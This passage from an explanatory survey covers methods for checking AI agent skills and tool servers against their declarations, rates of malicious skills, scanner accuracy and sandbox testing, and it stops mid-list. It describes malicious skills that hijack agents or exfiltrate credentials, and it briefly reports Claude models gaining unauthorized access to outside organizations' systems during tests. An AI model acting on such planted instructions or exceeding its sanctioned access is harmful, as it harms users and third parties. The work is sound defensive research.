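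Each reviewer checked roughly 500 skills a day, or one a minute, for about nine working days. At that pace, they could easily have missed an undeclared operation in a long script, in which case the true recall would be lower. The reviewers also agreed with all 1,106 of SkillScope's "coarser description" verdicts, which is surprising for independent judgments, especially since the paper describes the line between a coarser description and an inconsistency as partly subjective.

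He and colleagues tested the parts of the system on a random sample of 300 skills, 38 of which had confirmed inconsistencies.

| Version | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillScope | 36 | 5 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Without the category list | 34 | 13 | 72.3% | 89.5% |
| Raw code instead of the graph | 30 | 3 | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Neither | 31 | 16 | 66.0% | 81.6% |

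The model treated more harmless details as inconsistencies when it didn't have the category list. It also missed more inconsistencies without the graph, mostly because it failed to connect distant parts of the code. Each difference amounts to only a few skills, but both are plausible. A reviewer who asks a language model to check a skill will probably get better results by first listing the sensitive operations and how data moves between them.

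### Which text counts as the declaration

In BIV, Wu and colleagues treat the instructions in the body of SKILL.md as behavior, while in SkillScope, He and colleagues treat the whole file as the description. Suppose the header of a weather skill mentions only forecasts, and the body tells the agent to read an API key and send it with each request. BIV would report an undeclared use of credentials, because the header doesn't mention them. SkillScope would treat code that does this as consistent with the description, because the description includes the body.

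This difference helps explain why He and colleagues confirmed inconsistencies in only 9.4 percent of skills, a much smaller share than BIV flagged, though the two studies also used different collections and standards. What should count as the declaration depends on whom it is meant to inform. Someone who installs a skill after reading only the marketplace summary hasn't agreed to what the body of SKILL.md contains, but a company whose staff read the whole file before approving a skill can reasonably treat the file as the declaration.

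In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this all-or-nothing choice by classifying each passage as a declaration, part of the implementation, or both. An instruction to run a script and upload the result is part of the implementation. An example command that shows a supported option is a declaration, because it implies that the option works.

### Comparing behaviors as well as sets

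SkillProbe, by Guo and colleagues, compares sets of declared and actual capabilities, as BIV does, but uses separate agents for the documentation and the code. The first agent uses text patterns to find declared capabilities. The second combines program analysis with a language model and traces the data that enters and leaves sensitive calls. A third agent translates both lists into standard names. SkillProbe then assigns one of its four classes (match, over-declaration, under-declaration or mixed).

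The definitions leave a gap because they count a skill as mixed only if D and A overlap. A skill that declares only that it reads files but actually only deletes them fits none of the classes, since its D and A have nothing in common. A reviewer should treat such a skill as at least as suspicious as a mixed one.

Guo and colleagues don't report precision or recall for this comparison. They ran SkillProbe on 20 popular skills with each of eight language models. The share of skills that received a warning ranged from 5 percent with GPT-5.2-Codex to 45 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These verdicts also cover malicious code and dangerous combinations of skills, so the spread doesn't come from the capability comparison alone. Still, a skill's result can depend heavily on which model checks it.

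Even an exact comparison of capability sets would miss some mismatches. Suppose a skill's documentation states that its export command produces JSON by default, but the code produces CSV. The sets would still match, because the documented and actual behavior both involve writing a file.

Meng and colleagues' tool, SkillConsist, can detect this because it records each behavior as a condition, an object and an effect, together with its location in the skill. For the export command, the records might look like this:

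| | Condition | Object | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | user gives no format | exported file | JSON |
| Implementation | user gives no format | exported file | CSV |

The condition and object match but the effect doesn't, so SkillConsist reports a conflict. The other two kinds of finding it reports are declared behavior that isn't implemented and implemented behavior that isn't declared.

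One sentence often corresponds to several steps of code. "Synchronizes your email" might cover logging in, downloading messages and saving them. SkillConsist therefore links the records on each side into a graph. It takes a behavior from one graph, looks for a matching record in the other, and adds connected records until together they cover the whole behavior. It then repeats the search in the other direction. Before reporting that something is missing, it must confirm that it searched every relevant part of the skill. If it can't, it records the result as unknown.

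The researchers tested SkillConsist on the 500 most downloaded ClawHub skills and 133 from Skill-Inject, a collection built for research on attacks. People had found inconsistencies in 319 of these 633 skills. SkillConsist identified inconsistent skills with a precision of 86.9 percent and a recall of 89.0 percent. It located only 257 of the 442 individual inconsistencies, or 58.1 percent, and about a third of the locations it reported were wrong. A reviewer could use it to choose which skills to inspect, but would still have to check each finding and look for inconsistencies it missed.

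Precision depended most on the requirement to complete a search before reporting something missing. Without it, findings rose from 858 to 5,792, and false findings from 278 to 5,039. When SkillConsist could match only single records instead of connected groups, its recall for locations fell by about half.

Meng and colleagues also tested an adapted version of SkillScope, which found only 8.3 percent of the inconsistent Skill-Inject skills and 0.8 percent of those from ClawHub. SkillScope is designed to detect security-relevant behavior beyond the description, not a missing feature or a wrong default format. Only 41 of the 442 inconsistencies were undeclared behavior, while 218 were missing features and 183 were conflicts, so the low detection rates are weak evidence of how well SkillScope does its intended task.

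A simpler approach is to measure how similar the parts of a skill are. *Cross-Layer Misalignment Detection in Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a model that converts the metadata (M), instructions (I) and other resources (R) into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates:

score = a × sim(M, I) + b × sim(M, R) + c × sim(I, R)

Here, "sim" is the similarity of two vectors, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. During training, the model learns to give real skills higher scores than corrupted versions. A low score could help a marketplace choose skills to inspect, but it doesn't identify which capability is undeclared. In a long script, one line that reads a password might also have little effect on the overall similarity.

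### Misleading descriptions of tools

For a tool server, the check compares each tool's description, which the agent reads, with the tool's code, which the agent usually can't see. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, give the example of a tool described as retrieving a user's profile from a database. In one version, its code also updates the user's last access time, while in another it deletes the user's record. The agent would see the same description in both cases.

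The researchers' tool, MCPDiFF, traces which functions call which others and has a language model summarize what each chain of calls does. Another summary covers the features in the project's documentation. MCPDiFF converts the summaries into vectors and calculates how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. It ignores features that the documentation lists but the code lacks, because the researchers were looking for hidden behavior.

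Li and colleagues applied MCPDiFF to 10,240 servers.

| Functionality covered by the documentation | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to nearly 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Less than 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The paper describes the last two groups, roughly 13 percent of servers, as having substantial mismatches. It examines three servers in more detail. One was documented as giving read-only access to GitHub but had a function that changes user information. The documentation of another, for a brokerage service, omitted the functions that place and cancel orders. The third, a framework for developers, had an undocumented function that can stop any process on the computer.

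These cases are clearer evidence of incomplete documentation than of deception of an agent. MCPDiFF reads the project's README and manifest, but an agent receives a separate name and description for each tool. If the brokerage server offers a tool called submit_order, the agent will see it even if the README doesn't mention it. A function that stops processes may be an internal helper that no agent can call. Li and colleagues don't describe any test in which an agent used these functions or report how often MCPDiFF's classifications were correct.

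*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each tool's name, input schema and description with its code. In one example, a tool described as looking up the weather also saves the city to the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this information for recommendations, but neither the user nor the agent would know that the tool keeps it.

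Shi and colleagues distinguish a tool's function from its side effects. They consider a tool inconsistent if its function covers more or less than its description, or if it has a side effect that the description omits. They define seven types of mismatch using variations on a file-search tool.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | searches local files | also searches cloud storage |
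| Overclaimed function | searches local and cloud files | searches only local files |
| Wrong function | searches local files | deletes a file |
| Ambiguous function | "processes" local files | searches them by name |
| Heavy use of resources | searches local files | first indexes the whole disk |
| Changed system state | searches local files | also changes the folder's permissions |
| Data leak | searches local files | also uploads the search terms |

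DCIChecker collects the code of each tool, including helper functions up to three calls away, and asks a language model to compare it with the tool's description. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a sample of 400 real tools, 197 had descriptions that were inconsistent with their code. When asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model found only 93 of these. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all 197 but also flagged 53 consistent tools. DCIChecker therefore asks both questions and uses a third to settle disagreements, which occurred for 153 of the 400 tools. It found 192 of the inconsistent tools, with 8 false alarms.

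The resulting recall of 97.5 percent is probably higher than DCIChecker would achieve in ordinary use, because half of the sample was tools it had flagged, and it flagged only 1,907 of the 17,030 tools with descriptions. Of the 200 sampled tools that it had passed, 5 were inconsistent. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, it missed about 380, and its recall is closer to 83 percent. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 5 cases.

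Of the mismatches DCIChecker reported, 35 percent were overclaimed functions, the most common type, and 25 percent were undeclared side effects. One tool described as giving local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. Another 2,170 tools had no description, possibly because their developers didn't realize that the software kit takes the description from a comment in the code.

Shi and colleagues also rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published description, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools. The test disadvantaged MCPDiFF because it is designed to ignore overclaimed functions and because DCIChecker's results determined the sample.

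### What extraction from files can miss

SkillConsist supplements its analysis with some controlled runs, but the other tools only read files. They can miss a connection between two files even when they read both. In JavaScript and shell scripts, BIV links a source to a sink only if they are in the same file, so if one file reads credentials and another sends them, BIV can record both capabilities but not the chain between them. SkillScope can follow such a chain if the files import or call each other in a way it recognizes.

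With tool servers, an analyzer may not find the code where a tool begins. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examined 200 server projects and found many ways of registering tools, but at least one commercial analyzer mainly recognized the simple ones. Analyzers also vary in how well they support different programming languages. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static analyzer detected both of the deliberately vulnerable Python servers in a test collection but none of the seven JavaScript ones. The same system detected all seven when it ran them in a sandbox.

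Some code chooses a function or an address only at run time. In He and colleagues' example, the API key goes to an address held in a variable called `endpoint`. If the script sets that variable to a fixed address, a reviewer can find it there. If the address comes from a configuration file or a server's reply, it may not appear in the skill's code.

A skill can also load content after the review. Its instructions might tell the agent to open a web page and follow the steps there, and the page's owner can change those steps at any time. BIV can record that the skill uses the network, but not what the page will later contain. Remote tool servers pose a similar problem, because the operator may not be running the published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis of 39,884 code repositories didn't test any deployed servers.

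How a reviewer should interpret the most common findings depends on where the data goes. In BIV's largest group of similar mismatches, with 11,870 cases, skills send credentials over the network without declaring it. Of the 413 inconsistencies that SkillScope correctly identified, 212 involve undeclared credentials sent to outside services. Many skills have to send a key to the service that issued it to identify the user. BIV doesn't store the destination, so its record looks the same if a skill sends that key to an unrelated party.

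SkillScope keeps the address when it appears in the call, so a reviewer can check whether it belongs to the service named in the description. Otherwise, the reviewer has to find where the code sets the address. If the skill sets it at run time, the reviewer has to run the skill with a fake key and see where the key goes.

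## Deciding which mismatches matter

Estimates of how many skills have a mismatch differ widely. Wu and colleagues report that 80.0 percent of the skills in OpenClaw's registry have at least one, while He and colleagues confirmed a mismatch in 9.4 percent of the skills they studied. A company that acted on the first figure would have to investigate about four in five of the skills it wanted to install. Neither figure measures how many skills are dangerous.

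### Why the estimates range from 9 to 91 percent

Wu and colleagues, who built the tool BIV, got 80.0 percent when they counted skills with the same name as one and left out mismatches that fitted no group of similar cases. The share rose to 91.0 percent when they counted every skill separately and included all mismatches.

Much of the gap between BIV and SkillScope, He and colleagues' tool, comes from their definitions. About 46 percent of BIV's mismatches are over-declarations, which SkillScope doesn't look for. SkillScope also treats the whole of SKILL.md as the declaration, so more text could account for what the code does. He and colleagues also put 24.3 percent of skills in a separate class because the descriptions were only less detailed than the code. In 419 of these 1,106 skills, the code used specific file paths or saved reports that the text covered only in general terms. In another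 135, the code kept logs or debugging records that the text didn't list. BIV could report some of these details as undeclared capabilities. But even if He and colleagues had counted all 1,106 skills as mismatches, their total would have been only 33.7 percent.

The two studies also drew on different collections. Wu and colleagues scanned a whole registry, including skills that contain only instructions. The study by He and colleagues covered skills with code, and 17.6 percent of its sample came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may document their skills more carefully than most developers do.

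In He and colleagues' study, human review lowered the share of skills flagged by SkillScope only slightly, from 10.7 percent to 9.4 percent. Nobody has reviewed BIV's results for the whole registry, so its figure could still fall. Fan and colleagues also checked their findings by hand, but still found at least one inconsistency in 67 percent of 575 skills because they counted problems such as conflicting version numbers and dead links.

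For a reviewer concerned about undisclosed access, the 9.4 percent is the most useful of these figures because it excludes unused declarations and harmless detail. He et al. did not try to judge whether the developers of those skills meant harm.

### Sorting mismatches by intent

Wu and colleagues did try, using a two-step classifier. It first applies 15 rules in order, and the first rule that matches decides the label. One rule labels credential access combined with outgoing network traffic as credential theft, and another labels over-declarations that no earlier rule matched as excess permissions or documentation errors. The rules settled 45.9 percent of the cases. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the rest, processing all of a skill's mismatches together so it could recognize a sequence such as stealing a key and then sending it away.

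The classifier attributed 81.1 percent of 163,754 labeled mismatches to oversight and 18.9 percent to adversarial intent. Another 86,952 mismatches received no label. The oversight group includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, and excluding them lowers its share to 80.1 percent. Felt and colleagues similarly attributed unused Android permissions mostly to developer error.

The overall split between oversight and adversarial labels depends heavily on over-declarations, which the classifier mostly labels as oversight. If all the adversarial labels belong to undeclared capabilities, about 31 percent of the labeled undeclared capabilities are adversarial. The adversarial share also varies greatly by type.

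| Undeclared behavior | Labeled adversarial |
|---|---|
| Instructions that manipulate the agent | 96% |
| Decoding hidden text and running it | 90% |
| Downloading a file and running it | 86% |
| Reading data and sending it out | 58% |
| Using credentials | 56% |
| Using the network | 37% |
| Running programs | 12% |
| Using the file system | 10% |
| Copying data from one file to another | 8% |

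Some of these percentages largely follow from the rules. The first rule labels any instruction that manipulates the agent as hijacking, so a figure near 100 percent is almost inevitable. BIV doesn't record where data goes, so the credentials figure may include skills that merely failed to mention a key they send to the service that issued it.

No one has checked the intent labels against human judgment. The two annotators who reviewed a sample of BIV's mismatches judged only whether the skill had the capability, not why its author had not declared it. Wu and colleagues present the flagged skills as candidates for review and stress that a label describes the skill, not its author's state of mind.

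The table is still a reasonable guide to what to inspect first. An undeclared file write has many innocent explanations, while code that decodes hidden text and runs it has few. Wu and colleagues suggest a full security review for the 5.0 percent of skills that seem to combine several steps of an attack, a closer look at another 16.8 percent, and better documentation for 57.9 percent. A company with 200 typical skills would need about 10 full reviews and 34 shorter ones.

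### How many skills are malicious

The same classifier rated 8.8 percent of the registry's skills as malicious. Studies with stricter evidence found much lower rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, USENIX Security, 2026) searched 98,380 skills from two other registries for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the original collection.

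That figure is a lower bound. The researchers reviewed a sample of 413 candidates from the 4,130 they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 93.2 percent of the sample contained behavior that runs only under a condition the 60-second test never created. If all such candidates were malicious, the share would be about 4 percent.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the registry's own verdicts on 67,453 OpenClaw skills. The registry rated 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent malicious. A language model gave nearly all of these verdicts. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill rated suspicious, a controller for Roku devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer, did what it promised but also accepted commands through channels that its documentation didn't properly disclose.

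| Source | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | company's audit of ClawHub | 11.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | prediction by a classifier | 8.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | registry's automated verdict | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | sandbox test and two human reviewers | 0.16% |

Timing explains part of the spread. Koi Security examined ClawHub around the time of a large malicious campaign, and its count of malicious skills later rose from 341 to 824 as the marketplace grew. A few publishers can also change these percentages a great deal. One actor produced 85 skills from a single template, each imitating a different brand, and these made up 54.1 percent of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

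Liu and colleagues found undocumented behavior in 115 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (73.2 percent), most often connections to undisclosed network addresses. They call comparing documentation with behavior the most productive way to find malicious skills, and argue that honest developers have no reason to hide functions. But honest developers also forget to mention things, as He and colleagues' 9.4 percent suggests. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, and 73 percent of malicious skills and 9.4 percent of the others had undisclosed behavior, about 7 percent of the skills with undisclosed behavior would be malicious. A skill with undisclosed behavior would then be about seven times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random, but an innocent explanation would still be far more likely.

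Some malicious skills state the harmful behavior in text that users seldom read. The SKILL.md of one email skill included an instruction to blind-copy messages to an attacker's address without asking or telling the user. SkillScope counts all of SKILL.md as the description, so code that did the same thing would have matched it. Of the 632 harmful elements that Liu and colleagues cataloged, 84.2 percent were in SKILL.md files and 8.5 percent were in code.

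### How well BIV finds real malware

Wu and colleagues summarize BIV's results on their 906 test skills with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a low value on either measure lowers the score. BIV scored 0.949 on the whole collection but only 0.68 on the pool that contained real malware. It caught more than 95 percent of the attacks the researchers generated themselves.

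The researchers compared BIV with two simpler methods. One was the rule-based part of Cisco's Skill Scanner. The other gave Claude Opus 4.6 the whole skill and asked for a security verdict in a single pass.

| Method | F1, all 906 skills | F1, real-malware pool | Real malware caught (of 44) | Good skills flagged (of 410) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's rules | 0.44 | 0.26 | 17 | 68 |
| Single pass by Claude | 0.81 | 0.47 | 14 | 2 |
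| BIV | 0.95 | 0.68 | 28 | 10 |

BIV used the same version of Claude for its verdicts as the single pass did, so its advantage probably comes from the list of capabilities and data flows it gives the model, and from the fixed rule that can override the model. Structured evidence doubled the number of real malicious skills caught but also added eight false alarms.

The real-malware result is uncertain because the sample is small. BIV caught 28 of 44, so its true recall could plausibly be between 49 and 76 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.6, it caught 38 of the 44, though its overall F1 was almost unchanged.

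The 44 skills came from the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. By the time Wu and colleagues looked for them, most of the original repositories had disappeared, and they could retrieve only 56. They excluded 12 of these because they found nothing malicious when they ran the skills or read the files. Liu and colleagues may have mislabeled some of the 12, or their developers may have removed the harmful code in the meantime, as happened with the presentation skill that contained a hidden remote-control program.

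### What a flag means when malware is rare

In that pool, about one skill in ten was malicious, which is far more than most estimates for a registry. As with apps and packages, the share of flags that are right depends on how common malicious skills are:

share of flags that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here, p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. On the pool with real malware, BIV's recall was 0.64 and its false positive rate was 2.4 percent (10 of 410).

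Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, of which 1 percent are malicious. BIV would catch 64 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 238 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 64 of the 302 flags, or 21 percent, would be right. The next table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest estimates above.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills | Caught | Good skills flagged | Flags that are right |
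|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 16 | 10 | 240 | 4% |
| 1% | 100 | 64 | 238 | 21% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 768 | 211 | 78% |

The same flag can therefore warrant different responses. During a campaign like the one on ClawHub, a reviewer could reasonably block every flagged skill before investigating, but in a quieter registry that policy would mostly block the work of honest developers.

A skill that passes is not necessarily safe either. In the 1 percent example, BIV would pass about 9,700 skills, 36 of them malicious. Passing the scan would lower the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 270, which may still be too high for a skill that handles passwords or payments.

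The less sensitive single pass by Claude would produce fewer false alarms. With its error rates, if 1 percent of skills were malicious, about 40 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would catch only about 32 of the 100 malicious skills. The better method for a company depends on how much time it has for reviews and how much damage a missed malicious skill could do.

### Why scanner results vary so much

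The calculation is only as accurate as its error rates, and published rates for skill scanners vary widely. The table shows results for different versions of Cisco's scanner.

| Test | Version | Malicious skills caught | Good skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | rules | 35% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | rules, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | default | 91% | 55% |
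| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *SkillSentry* | with a language model | 97% | 54% |

The settings explain part of the variation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, gave the scanner only each skill's main file and ignored its less serious alerts, so it rarely flagged anything. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a test with 80 malicious and 60 benign skills in which the scanner used a lower threshold and flagged skills often. Adding a language model made the scanner miss more malicious skills and raise more false alarms. *SkillSentry* (2026) attributes such false alarms to scanners that judge an operation from the code or description alone. Its method runs the skill and checks whether the advertised task needs the operation's effect, and its false positive rate stayed below 5 percent.

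Liu and colleagues examined why Cisco's rules flag so many good skills. The rules flagged fake passwords in test files as leaks and routine commands for clearing temporary files as destructive. They also flagged a harmless Python function that prepares text searches as an attempt to run injected code, because the two have similar names. Even if the scanner had caught all 157 confirmed malicious skills, at most 1.1 percent of its flags would have been correct.

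A detector can also learn the style of the collections it was trained on instead of the signs of an attack. Wang and colleagues combined 9,740 skills from many public collections and trained simple classifiers on the words in their instructions. When they tested the best classifier on skills drawn at random from the same collections, it wrongly flagged 9.4 percent of the good ones. On collections it had not seen, it still caught 95.6 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4 percent of the good ones. It had apparently learned what good skills looked like in its training data and treated unfamiliar styles as malicious.

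Real malware can be easier to detect than generated attacks, although it was harder for BIV. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, caught 21.6 percent of the malicious skills in a benchmark of mostly generated samples, but 87.9 percent of the 703 samples collected from the wild. However, two accounts had published 81 percent of those wild samples, so a scanner that recognized their few campaigns would score well even if it found little else.

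The ranking of tools can change too. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces SkillTrustBench, a benchmark on which the AI-Infra-Guard scanner reached an F1 above 0.98 with the strongest language models. In *MalSkillBench*, the same scanner was among the two best on the full benchmark but caught only 74.0 percent of the wild samples. A company choosing a scanner would learn more by running it on skills the company already uses and has reviewed. This would at least show how many false alarms to expect.

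Even with several scanners, someone still has to judge which mismatches matter. In the OpenClaw data, Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector, a tool that examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent of the skills that the registry rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8 percent. Among skills rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7 percent and SkillSpector 75.3 percent. The tools look for different problems, so requiring them to agree would discard most of what each one finds. SkillSpector also flagged about a third of the skills rated clean, often because they had powerful but openly disclosed functions.

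### When a mismatch makes an agent fail

A mismatch can also do harm without malice, by leading an agent into a mistake. Fan and colleagues tested how often this happens. They had confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, and they chose cases they could turn into tasks, building 49 tasks with one inconsistency each. They wrote each request so that the most direct solution would use the faulty part of the skill, and a program checked the result.

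Three models attempted every task three times without the skill, with the original skill and with a repaired version. The repair fixed the inconsistency and changed as little else as possible. The researchers attributed a model's failure to the inconsistency only if the relevant check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one. The table's scores are the average share of checks passed.

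| Model | No skill | Original | Repaired | Followed the error into failure | Met the error but recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

All three models did better with a faulty skill than with none, so discarding every skill that has an inconsistency would usually make an agent less useful. Repairing the skill helped Haiku most and DeepSeek least. DeepSeek opened the skill in every run, but it more often noticed that something was wrong and found another way. Across the three models, runs that recovered still spent an average of 12.3 turns on the wrong path, about 28 percent of the run.

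Documented features missing from the code were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 41 of the 97 runs in which a model followed the error. Models recovered more often when the documentation and the code contradicted each other, doing so in 13 of 18 such cases. A reviewer concerned with reliability should therefore first check that the code provides the documented features. In a security review, undeclared capabilities should come first because they matter more than missing ones.

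The experiment can't be used to rank security risks, because Fan and colleagues largely set aside undocumented behavior and checked only whether the agent completed the task. A weather skill that produced a correct forecast and also sent the user's credentials to a stranger could have passed every check. The failure rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks so that the agent would encounter the error.

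Repairs can also make results worse. In 103 pairs of runs, the relevant check failed with both the original and the repaired skill. The repair reduced the number of failed checks in 38 of these pairs but increased it in 28, where the score fell by an average of 0.38. Removing one error had sometimes led the agent to take a worse approach. Someone who corrects a skill should therefore rerun its usual tasks before putting it back into use.

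## Watching a component run, before and after approval

Fan and colleagues had to run skills to find out which inconsistencies made an agent fail. Security reviewers also run components when reading the files doesn't settle a question. Their observations apply only to the version they ran, and many components change after approval.

### A sandbox test from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer wants to test the hypothetical weather skill, which declares network and calendar access and offers forecasts for the day's appointments. The reviewer installs an agent and the skill on a separate machine, usually a virtual one, that holds no real data. The reviewer then adds decoys, such as a fake credentials file, an invented calendar and a few documents that look private. Each decoy contains a unique piece of text, so the reviewer can recognize it in outgoing traffic.

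The network needs the most care, because the skill may stop early if it can't fetch a forecast, but a test with an open connection can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had enabled internet access on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

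Those were tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off, so a weather skill is much less likely to cause such trouble. The reviewer should still confirm that the sandbox can't reach outside addresses, then let through only the requests the test needs and answer the rest with fake replies. The drawback is that if the skill tries to download harmful instructions from an outside server, the reviewer will see the request but not the instructions.

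Next, the reviewer tests the skill by asking for forecasts for several cities and for the appointments in the fake calendar. The reviewer also tries a city that doesn't exist, runs any installation script and restarts the agent, since some code runs only then. Meanwhile, the sandbox records which files the skill opens, which programs it starts, what it sends over the network and which tools the agent calls. The recording software should run outside the agent, because the agent's account of its work may be incomplete.

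Finally, the reviewer compares the record with the declaration.

| Record | Declared | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a city name to the weather service | yes | match |
| Opened the fake credentials file | no | undeclared |
| Sent the fake key to an unknown address | no | undeclared, and strong evidence of theft |
| Never opened the calendar | yes | over-declared, or the test missed the feature |

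Zenity (2026) offers a free service, AI Total, that automates this procedure. A live agent uses the skill in a sandbox with fake credentials and files, and the service compares the recorded behavior with the skill's declared purpose. Zenity reports that its researchers found dozens of malicious skills, one of which had been installed more than 250,000 times over several months without detection. The announcement doesn't include recall or a false positive rate, so it's unclear how many malicious skills the service misses.

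### How Hulk tested browser extensions

Researchers had to solve many of the same problems for browser extensions, which can read and change the web pages a user visits. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) ran 48,332 Google Chrome extensions, most of them from the Chrome Web Store, in a monitored environment.

An extension may act only on certain websites, so Hulk has to choose which pages to visit. It visits addresses found in the extension's manifest and code, along with popular sites that malicious extensions often target. It also uses decoy pages called HoneyPages, which create whatever elements an extension looks for. If the extension searches for a password field, the HoneyPage adds one and returns it.

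Some extensions respond to browser events instead, such as a request for a new page. Hulk triggers these responses by simulating events for the million most popular web domains, which takes less than 10 seconds per extension on average. Hulk records the extension's calls to Chrome's special functions, the code the extension adds to pages and its network traffic. It then uses a set of rules to label the extension malicious, suspicious or benign.

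Hulk labeled 130 extensions malicious (0.3 percent) and 4,712 suspicious (9.7 percent). The table shows some of the behaviors behind these labels.

| Behavior | Extensions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Adds code from another site to a page | 2,672 | suspicious |
| Makes web requests that return errors | 2,322 | suspicious |
| Prevents the user from removing it | 56 | malicious |
| Takes passwords from forms | 39 | malicious |
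| Records keystrokes | 23 | malicious |

Permissions would have been a poor guide to these extensions, because the benign ones requested much the same permissions as the malicious and suspicious ones. Testing only the advertised function would not have worked either. Split Screen, an extension with 52,000 users, displayed two tabs in one window as promised, but it also secretly changed the addresses of shopping sites so that its developer earned a commission on purchases.

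Hulk's rules are based on an extension's behavior, not its description, which can matter when the extension discloses what it does. Another extension redirected commissions in a similar way but openly asked users to support a charity by shopping at Amazon. Its users knew about the arrangement, but it could still take commissions from other websites that had referred the customer.

The researchers noted one false alarm, an extension that allowed only one open tab and so closed the settings page Hulk was using for a test. They couldn't measure recall. Hulk didn't test for behavior that depended on the time or the user's location, and it could miss behavior that required a particular account or user action. It could detect that an extension recorded keystrokes, but without data-flow analysis it couldn't automatically tell whether the keystrokes left the computer. Kapravelos and colleagues acknowledged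 that an extension might recognize a HoneyPage and behave well there, and suggested making the pages less predictable.

### How many runs are enough

Even without deliberate evasion, a test can miss behavior that is rare. If a behavior appears in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

For a behavior that appears once in 1,000 runs, p is 0.001. A reviewer who carries out 1,000 runs might expect to see it, but the chance of missing it is:

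(1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

| Runs | Chance of missing the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

By the same formula, after 1,000 clean runs a reviewer can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 0.3 percent. That may be enough for a skill that one person uses twice a week, but if a skill runs a million times a month, a behavior with p = 0.1 percent would still appear about 1,000 times.

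The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the behavior depends on the question, asking "What's the weather in Paris?" a thousand times is closer to running a single test.

It also assumes that p is the same in the sandbox as in real use, which is false when a component reacts to its surroundings. If the weather skill steals credentials only after a date next spring, p is zero in every test before that date, so the chance of missing the theft, (1 − p)^n, is 1 however large n is. Liu and colleagues' sandbox tests may have missed malicious skills for this reason.

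The condition can be as ordinary as the operating system. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) describes a skill that installs a password thief on Windows. A Linux sandbox would probably not have exposed it.

Varying the test conditions often helps more than repeating the same test. Five dates, three operating systems, four locations and two types of account make 120 combinations, and trying ten different requests in each would take 1,200 runs. But the reviewer still tests only the conditions that someone thought to include. Reading the code can reveal others, such as a check for a particular date, which the reviewer can then recreate in the sandbox.

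### Testing an agent against its declared skills

When the component is a complete agent, a reviewer can write tests from its declaration. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source tool that does this. The tool reads an agent card, a document that lists the agent's skills so that other agents can decide which tasks to give it.

Red Hat's example is a weather agent described as looking up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust generates three kinds of request:

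- In scope: the current weather in Paris, which the agent should look up.
- Out of scope: scheduling a meeting, which it should refuse.
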